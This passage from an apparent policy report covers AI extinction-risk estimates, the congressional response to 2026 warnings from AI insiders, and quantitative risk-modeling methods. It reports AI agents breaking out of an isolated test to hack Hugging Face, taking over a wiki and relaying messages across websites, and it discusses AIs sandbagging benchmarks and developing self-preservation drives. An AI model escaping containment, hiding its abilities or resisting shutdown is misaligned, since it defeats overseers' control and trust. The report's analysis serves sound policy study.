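The estimates cover different periods. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it would come to about 0.05% per decade, and the AI experts' 3% would come to about 0.4%. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a decade is at least 200 times the first and 26 times the second. The even spread is a simplification, but an official who compared "3%" with "more than 10%" without adjusting for the period would badly underestimate how far apart the estimates are.

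Some forecasters also estimate the chance of extinction if powerful AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish the chance of extinction this century from the chance of extinction once transformative AI exists, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Suppose two researchers both think such AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction. If one gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other 30%, their overall estimates are 9% and 3%, even though they agree about how dangerous it would be. Growiec and Prettner list predicted arrival dates from 2027 to 2047, so two people's estimates for the next decade could differ only because they disagree about timing.

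The experts also disagree about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that humans can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

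Academics and AI safety researchers disagreed especially sharply about whether people can always turn off AI that behaves badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers averaged 1.29. Only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a fellowship that Field also belonged to, so the direction of the disagreement is more reliable than its size.

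Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and avoid being shut down. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. But worried people are more likely to read about safety, so teaching these concepts to the others might not change their estimates much. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's project studied each other's arguments, and their estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100.

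Experts mostly agreed on a less exact question. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, although 43% thought people overstate those risks. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. A lawmaker who only wanted to hold a hearing could still defend it with the 77%, without choosing between the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 10%.

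Growiec and Prettner argue that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, because the loss would be so great. If so, the difference between 0.38% and 3% may affect how much to spend more than whether to spend. That reasoning only helps officials who can justify the lower figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that they can.

### What lawmakers had done before the warnings

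In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability. Its force came from its signatories and from the comparison with dangers that governments already took seriously.

Officials who acted over the next two years mostly didn't rely on a probability of extinction either. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which companies can measure. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against mass-casualty disasters. He wrote that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."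 He wanted evidence of what AI systems could do and how fast that was changing, which a survey of researchers' opinions would not have provided.

Campaigners learned to present the risk in a similar way. ControlAI, an advocacy group, published an account in 2025 of briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians, most of whom knew little about AI beyond using chatbots. The group asked them to support a statement that cited the Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who had warned of extinction, and gave no percentage. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by the end of the year. ControlAI has an obvious interest in describing its briefings as a success, and politicians risk little by signing a statement. But the wording suggests that the campaigners expected names to persuade politicians better than a number would.

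In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the government test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause harmful incidents. The senators did not need an agreed probability to justify the bill, because part of its purpose was to produce better estimates.

Congress was also working on AI before anyone resigned. Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, told Reuters in July 2026 that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks" (Geo News, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules*, 2026). That month, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

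### Ten days in September

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that could improve itself. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." Solender reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity by leaving.

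Coxon did not put a percentage on the danger. In reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from existing models low, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Alignment means getting AI systems to act on human goals and values.

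Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. Maxwell (2026) shortened "more than 10%" to "10%" in the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, and wrote in the article that it applied "without proper safeguards," a condition Hubinger had not attached. A probability that assumes no safeguards would be a reason to add some, while an unconditional one already allows for whatever safeguards the forecaster expects. The warning in Sencer's 1976 memo also changed as it passed through the government, although it grew stronger.

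Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill requiring developers to include a human-operated "kill switch." Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for an international treaty.

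House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Trump administration were less alarmed. Johnson, who controlled the House schedule, warned against smothering American innovation, and the House had four more days in session before the election. President Donald Trump said on September 10 that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), and four days later he called the idea a hoax. Pentagon officials also dismissed the warnings, attributing them to a recurring panic about data centers, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

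The senior Democrat who thought such predictions usually damaged the credibility of whoever made them still wanted the government to look into AI. This lawmaker supported a special committee because its staff could learn the subject so that others wouldn't have to.

When the Associated Press canvassed Congress on September 15, members of both parties expected nothing to pass. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes Senator Mark Warner's explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." By then, Amodei had said the industry must slow down, and two other heads of leading companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, had agreed.

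### Officials who acted without accepting the estimate

The first concrete steps came from the White House. About two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump met technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who signed a voluntary agreement describing four layers of safety controls for advanced AI. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

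On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the task force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and say what the federal government is responsible for. The task force later gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

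Trump dismissed the extreme danger, then set up a procedure that covers some of it. He may have been responding to the hacking incidents, to the companies' own requests or to the coming election. He continued to oppose slowing AI development, arguing that restrictions could help China.

Anthropic, meanwhile, weakened its employees' case with a draft federal bill that it had been circulating to lawmakers. Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argues that it might make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Lawmakers can't check Hubinger's 10% estimate, but one who read the draft might reasonably wonder how seriously the company took the risk.

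### The three bills of December 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

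| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
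| Limits on the pace of development | Regulators could set them | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act revises an earlier bill that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new one. Celeste Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe depends on a probability of extinction, but the SAFE AI Act does address the route to disaster that Coxon described. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Whether or not the sponsors had Coxon in mind, a rule about AI improving itself is much easier to write than a rule about a 10% probability. British officials seem to have had a similar experience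 in 2020, when Cummings reportedly got more from an explanation of the epidemic than from a forecast.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, nearly two years into the decade Hubinger was talking about. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

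### What lawmakers were responding to

The number seems to have had little effect by itself. Hinton had given an estimate of 10–20% on television four weeks before Hubinger's post, and Amodei's estimate of 10–25% was also public. In an AI Impacts survey that Field cites, roughly 40% of researchers gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. Luna, Kelly and Cruz, the lawmakers Reuters quoted on September 11, mentioned a special session, the need to take the risks seriously and existing legislation, but none repeated the percentage.

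Hubinger's estimate did have an advantage over the 2023 survey's because its deadline fell within many lawmakers' careers. It also gave reporters a headline. Members of Congress may have called for action because constituents had read "10%," even if the members never used the figure themselves. Their public statements aren't enough to rule that out.

Who gave the warning probably mattered more. Coxon and Hubinger worked on the technology at one of the companies they were warning about, and other Anthropic employees backed them publicly. Lawmakers usually hear companies play down the risks of their products, so a warning from a company's own employees is surprising and harder to ignore. Rahm Emanuel, once President Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation.

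Yet insiders had spoken out before. More than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter in July asking the government to help slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI, and company heads had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Trump was also suspicious of the warnings because they came from insiders. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and concluded that the danger was a hoax, whereas Emanuel drew the opposite conclusion from the same behavior.

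Coxon's resignation may have reduced some of that suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that some investors thought could reach $2 trillion, so a cynic could take talk of dangerously powerful AI as advertising. Coxon wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt," and giving up his shares made the claim more believable. Economists call this a costly signal, because someone who didn't mean what he said would be less likely to give up the money.

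But giving up equity shows only that Coxon was sincere, and the senior Democrat who spoke to Solender thought he was wrong. Two other safety researchers, Josh Engels from Google DeepMind and Joe Benton from Anthropic, had also left for a research nonprofit and gave interviews that week. Hubinger, who supplied the number, kept his job. No lawmaker mentions the equity in these reports, so the main evidence that it mattered is its timing.

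The incidents had the clearest influence on what lawmakers wrote. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki for two months. In the week of Coxon's resignation, six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least 10 other websites.

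A week after the resignation, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Senate leaders to press for a vote on their bill. They cited the agents that had hacked public websites and said these incidents had "removed lingering doubts" that such agents could do serious damage. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) first reported the letter. Sanders invited Hinton to brief senators, but he also invited Ajeya Cotra, the independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders that cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers. That letter described the risks as "plausibly existential" but gave no percentage.

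A senator could defend the incidents more easily than Hubinger's 10%, because anyone who doubted the hacking could check the companies' own disclosures, while a senator who cited the 10% would have had to explain where it came from. A letter is therefore weak evidence of what moved the senators who wrote it, since they may have been frightened by the prediction and then cited the evidence that was easiest to defend. Hawley and Blumenthal had also introduced their bill a year before the warnings, so the incidents and the resignation can only explain why they pushed it again.

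After the July disclosures but before Coxon resigned, Congress was making slow progress through committees, and there was no comparable rush of members demanding action. The rush came within three days of his post, which suggests the warnings set it off. The timing doesn't show that the warnings would have had the same effect in a summer without any hacking, when lawmakers could have treated the danger as hypothetical.

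The election was also eight weeks away, and both parties were looking for issues. Most Democrats could blame Republican leaders for doing nothing, and several told Solender that AI would be a priority once they had a majority. So the rush of statements in September and the bills in December may partly reflect the campaign and its result.

Because the number, the insiders, the resignation, the incidents and the election all came within about four months, one episode can't show how much each contributed. Earlier episodes offer partial comparisons. The 2023 statement had famous signatories, but no recent incident, percentage or forfeited shares. Hinton's August interview had a percentage and recent incidents, but he no longer worked for an AI company. Neither set off a reaction in Congress like September's, which is some evidence that a probability isn't enough by itself. The most useful comparison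 would be an equally credible warning without a number, and Coxon's post came close to that for the short time before Hubinger replied.

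## Building AI risk models out of expert judgment

People who heard Hubinger's 10% estimate could not examine the judgments behind it. Some researchers are trying to build estimates of AI risk from smaller judgments that others can inspect one at a time. They borrowed the idea from nuclear engineers, who in the early 1970s had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened at a commercial power plant.

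### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, after three years of work by a team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex machine.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each later step. Emergency cooling either starts or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the building around the reactor either holds the radiation in or leaks. A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. For example, emergency cooling might fail if both its pumps break down or if the power goes out. If each pump fails one time in 100, the power fails one time in 1,000, and these failures are unrelated, the chance of losing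 the cooling is about 1/10,000 + 1/1,000, or 0.11%. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the reactor will have a broken pipe and no emergency cooling about once in 900,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often this accident would happen without having observed one, because they have seen many pumps break down.

The arithmetic is wrong when failures share a cause. If careless maintenance also disables both pumps at once one time in 500, the chance of losing the cooling nearly triples, to about 0.31%. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire in electrical cables that disabled several safety systems at once.

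Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978, the NRC's review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated how uncertain they were, but still recommended the method. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

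Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The NRC's rules had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Investigators of the accident urged the NRC to use the team's method more. In 1988 the agency asked plant owners to search each plant for weak points, and nearly all of them used the method to do so. In 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using it throughout its regulation.

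The NRC came to rely on a method whose best-known result it had partly disowned. The accident seems to have persuaded regulators that the method was good at finding weak points, whatever they thought of its overall risk estimates. They also never depended on probabilities alone. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the accident. AI companies can't yet offer comparable guarantees, because they train their systems on data instead of designing each part, so officials would have to rely more on the probabilities.

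### From a type of attack to an estimate of damage

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply similar logic to people who misuse AI, especially hackers. Most of the team works at the nonprofit SaferAI. They first define a scenario by choosing who attacks whom, and how. Their hacking categories allow 560 combinations, which they narrowed to nine, partly by dropping implausible ones such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military target.

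They then split each scenario into four factors that multiply together: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They break the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. For every factor, the researchers use incident reports and past cases to estimate a baseline, its value when attackers make little or no use of AI. A specialist reviews the baselines. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the researchers gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three.

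The next step is to find an indicator for each factor, something measurable about AI that bears on it. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they can run them cheaply on every new system. One benchmark, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles, and the time the fastest human team took on each puzzle gives a rough idea of its difficulty. The researchers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they ask experts to estimate the number of attackers, the chance of success, or the damage if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

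Finally, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo sampling, which astronomers also used to map where asteroid 2024 YR4 might go. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values to get a year's damage, and repeats the process many times. An official could use the results to find the chance that yearly damage exceeds, say, $1 billion. Others can rerun the program or put in their own answers, though a new panel of experts might give quite different answers.

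### Questioning and weighting the experts

The team questions its experts with a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts first answer alone. They then see one another's answers, discuss them and answer again in private, and the organizers combine the second set. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure she is that the truth lies within her range. For example, she might put the chance of success between 5% and 30%, with a best guess of 12%, and be 70% sure of the range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

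In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the protocol to a ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. To answer the full set of questions, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons, in each round. Superforecasters led the discussion.

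The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about quantities as the AI they had to imagine became more capable. One expert estimated only a third as many attackers with AI as the baseline without it, apparently because he or she had overlooked the baseline. Experts should arguably have given wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, but some hardly did. The correlation between an answer's distance from the average and the width of its range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

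Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight. Performance weighting, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed and Bamber and colleagues used for ice sheets, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges miss the truth once scores about 0.68, while one whose ranges miss it six times scores about 0.002. Cooke's method multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and drops anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. The second score usually varies much less, so experts can't gain much weight just by giving narrow ranges.

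Performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions with known answers, would help less with AI. Questions about past ransomware attacks would show which experts understand ransomware, but questions about an AI that doesn't exist yet have no known answers.

Because experts were hard to recruit, the team used human estimates of AI's effect for only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures. The human experts and the AI both answered the ransomware questions. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected total damage to rise far more, by over ten times as much in some comparisons. An official who read the results for the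 other eight scenarios would be relying mostly on one AI model's opinion.

### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose an agency wants to know how many attacks of a certain kind will succeed next year. It has decent records of past attacks, and it asks experts how much AI will multiply the chance of success.

| Factor | Best guess | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 400 to 625 | Records |
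| Chance of success without AI | 2% | 1.6% to 2.5% | Records |
| Multiplier for AI's help | 3 | 1 to 9 | Expert judgment |

Without AI, 500 attempts with a 2% chance of success give 10 successful attacks a year. With AI, the best guess is 30. To find the range, note that the top of each range is a certain number of times the best guess: 1.25 times for attempts, 1.25 times for the chance of success, and 3 times for the multiplier. If the uncertainties are unrelated and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, they combine like this:

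√[(ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 3)²] ≈ √(0.05 + 0.05 + 1.21) ≈ 1.14

Since e raised to the power 1.14 is about 3.1, the range runs from 30 divided by about 3.1 to 30 multiplied by about 3.1, or roughly 10 to 94 attacks. The judged multiplier accounts for 92% of the total under the square root. If perfect records removed all doubt about the attempts and the baseline, the range would only shrink to between 10 and 90. If the agency instead learned that the multiplier was exactly 3, the range would shrink to between 22 and 41.

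Reviewers of a risk model can see which number to argue about. Suppose two experts agree that there would be 10 attacks without AI, but one thinks AI multiplies that number by 1.5 and the other thinks it does so by 6. The first expects 15 attacks and the second expects 60, although they agree about everything else. They could test the multiplier with an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a safe version of the task with AI's help and others attempt it without.

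Murray and colleagues found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the nine scenarios, presumably because they had asked how AI would affect all four factors. But the range of possible damage widened in almost every scenario as the imagined AI became more capable, so judgments about AI seem to have added much of the uncertainty here too.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to model the whole situation in which attacks happen, rather than one attack at a time. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for a variable, such as how well an AI works on its own or how strong the defenses are, and arrows show which variables influence which. A table at each point gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables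 that influence it. Murray and colleagues also use a simple Bayesian network, but they leave out how defenders might respond.

The network's main attraction is that analysts can use it to revise their estimates as evidence arrives. Suppose they give a 30% chance that AI substantially helps with some kind of attack, and that this help would raise the success rate of attempts from 2% to 6%. If 5 of the next 100 attempts succeed, Bayes' rule raises the probability that AI substantially helps from 30% to about 67%.

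An expert's opinion can enter the network as if it were data. If she puts a success rate at 30% and is about as sure as if she had seen ten cases, her view counts as three successes in ten. If 10 of 20 real attempts then succeed, the estimate becomes 13 in 30, or 43%. If she had been as sure as if she had seen 100 cases, the estimate would have moved only to 33%. The number of cases expresses analytic confidence as a figure, which officials usually get only in words.

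A large network needs a lot of expert judgment. A variable with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small and to answer narrow questions.

### What a workshop and a large survey found

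*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports on a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed both approaches. Murray and Jackson helped write the report, so it isn't an independent assessment of their methods, but it is fairly critical. The experts doubted that more detail would help while the data were poor, and warned that it could give a false sense of accuracy. They also noted that a set of scenarios covers only some of the ways things can go wrong, so their total risk may be best read as a minimum.

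They were also concerned about assuming that factors are independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time, but if the same AI skill decides all three, it succeeds 50% of the time. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by asking about each step assuming the previous one succeeded. But most current models treat their factors as independent, even though AI systems tend to improve at several skills together.

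The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models, as climate science does. Two models might give very different estimates of total damage but rank the same one of three safeguards as preventing the most harm. That shared result might be all an official needs to choose a safeguard.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the MIT and Queensland survey, which asked 272 experts for overall probabilities without a model. The survey used the Delphi method in late 2025. Over three rounds, experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and could revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With practical safeguards, five still had more than a 10% chance: dangerous AI capabilities,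 weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. None of the 24 fell to 5% or below. The panel thought that AI developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and that users and the public were most exposed.

"Catastrophic" covered a wide range of outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is roughly the estimated American cost of fixing the Y2K bug. The figures are also hard to add up. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 89% or more. If they were all the same catastrophe under different names, it would be about 21.5%, the panel's highest figure for a single risk. The true overlap is somewhere in between, and the survey doesn't measure it.

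Saeri and colleagues say the results summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." They published their data and the experts' reasons, so an official can see what the panel thought. But she can't change one assumption and see the effect on the 21.5%, as she could with even the small example above.

### Whether the arithmetic hides the guesswork

A skeptic could say that multiplying guesses only makes them look like science. One result from Murray and colleagues supports this complaint. In their scenario about espionage by the most capable governments, expected damage fell when the attackers got AI. The AI model that supplied the estimates reasoned that current tools might slightly slow such skilled attackers. It also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and a narrower range can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the example with invented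 numbers, the average is about 38 attacks a year because a few very high possibilities pull it above 30. If experts kept their best guess of 3 but narrowed their range to between 2 and 4.5, the average would drop by a sixth, to about 32, only because they had become more certain.

Murray and colleagues reply, much as Hickman did, that specific numbers let experts find where they disagree. The odd espionage result supports them too, because they could trace it to particular estimates, which nobody could do with Hubinger's 10%. A specific prediction can also turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage stays flat, its builders have to explain why.

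The reply works better for specialists than for officials, who may see only the total. Something like this happened with the Reactor Safety Study. Its summary gave the public a confident comparison with meteorites, and reviewers needed years to show how uncertain the numbers were. The test with three falsified figures is only modestly reassuring because it involved one reviewer and baseline figures, which he could compare with what he knew of past attacks. There is no similar check on the judgments about AI, which matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

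Checking an estimate also requires access to the detailed scenarios and figures behind it. Some workshop participants wanted only trusted bodies to see these, because the details could help attackers. These participants also thought that no organization should audit a model it had helped a developer build. An official could then tell the public who had checked an estimate, but the public couldn't check it. Intelligence estimates work roughly this way, and governments act on them, though the estimate on Iraq's weapons shows what can go wrong.

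Some AI companies will have to attempt this kind of analysis anyway. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the risk could lead to harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a score or a purely qualitative rating, so a company could comply without giving a probability.

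The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, but it is less clear what it can demand under the code. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), generally calls for companies to use "at least the state of the art" unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. However, the code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modeling, and the workshop's report found no consensus on what it is. So a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a risk model built on the judgments of nine experts, or of one AI playing five experts, is good enough.

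### Why loss of control is harder to model than misuse

The code covers four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Murray and colleagues think their method could extend to all four, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The method is least suited to loss of control, which is behind most estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

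Criminals attacked companies before they had AI, so experts estimating the risk of misuse can start from a baseline of 10 successful attacks a year and estimate how many times more there will be. This method fails for attempts by an AI to escape human control, because there were none before AI and multiplying a baseline of zero always gives zero. Murray and colleagues meet the same difficulty with any misuse that has never happened, such as amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. They say that picking a realistic absolute number is a different problem from estimating a relative change.

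Hackers' methods are also well documented. Murray and colleagues took their attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that real attackers have used. No equivalent catalog exists for loss of control, so two teams could divide it into completely different steps, and Grossi's example shows how much such choices can matter.

The indicators might fail as well. A hacking benchmark is useful only if the AI does its best on it. An AI that was trying to escape control might hide what it could do, and every factor tied to its test scores would then be too low. A shared cause misled engineers about pumps in the same way, on a smaller scale. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the chance that tests understate an AI's abilities, for this or other reasons, that chance would outweigh everything else in the model. Replacing scarce human experts with AI models would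 add to the problem, because the AI models would be judging the danger from systems like themselves.

Recent incidents provide a little data. The Hugging Face hack shows that an AI can get out of a closed test, and investigators could count how often this happens. Modelers could then replace one judgment in a loss-of-control scenario with a frequency. They would still have to judge whether an escaped AI could keep running for months, resist attempts to shut it down, and do harm that threatened everyone. Those later steps would probably account for most of the uncertainty in the overall risk estimate.

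## Tying a probability to a decision

Estimates of the risk from AI may stay uncertain for decades, but officials have to set budgets every year. They can do that with a rough probability if they know whether it is above or below a certain threshold.

### The break-even probability

A safety measure is worth paying for if it prevents, on average, more loss than it costs. An official should therefore act when

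p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster without the measure, r is the share of that probability the measure removes, L is the loss from the disaster and C is the cost of the measure. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, above which the measure is worth its cost:

break-even probability = C / (r × L)

In an invented example, a disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure cost $50 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.5%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the median AI expert at 3%, so the superforecasters would reject the measure and the experts would pay for it. If the measure cost $5 billion instead, the break-even probability would be 0.05%, and both groups would pay for it.

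The measure prevents $38 billion of losses on average by the superforecasters' estimate and $300 billion by the experts'. An official has to decide which estimate to trust only if the measure costs between those amounts. If it costs less, it is worth adopting on either estimate.

She may not need to be sure which group is right, even when the cost falls in the disputed range. If she gives the two groups equal weight, her estimate is 1.69%, well above the 0.5% she needs for the $50 billion measure. The measure would stop being worth the money only if she were more than 95% confident in the superforecasters.

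The share of the risk that a measure removes matters as much as the probability. If the $5 billion measure removed only 1% of the risk, its break-even probability would rise to 0.5% and the two groups would disagree again. Most surveys and tournaments have asked how likely an AI disaster is, but few have asked how much a particular law would reduce that chance.

### What the formula leaves out

An official may not know whether a measure helps at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think restrictions on AI would probably raise the risk of extinction. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance of raising it by a twentieth. On average it cuts the risk by a tenth, so its break-even probability is the same as before. But the official who signs it has a 40% chance of making things worse, and many people would hesitate at that, whatever the average.

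The formula also treats acting now and never acting as the only choices. Waiting can be better, as it was with asteroid 2024 YR4, unless the chance to act may disappear. Acting can also do harm that is hard to reverse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), warns that badly designed rules could favor large companies over startups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

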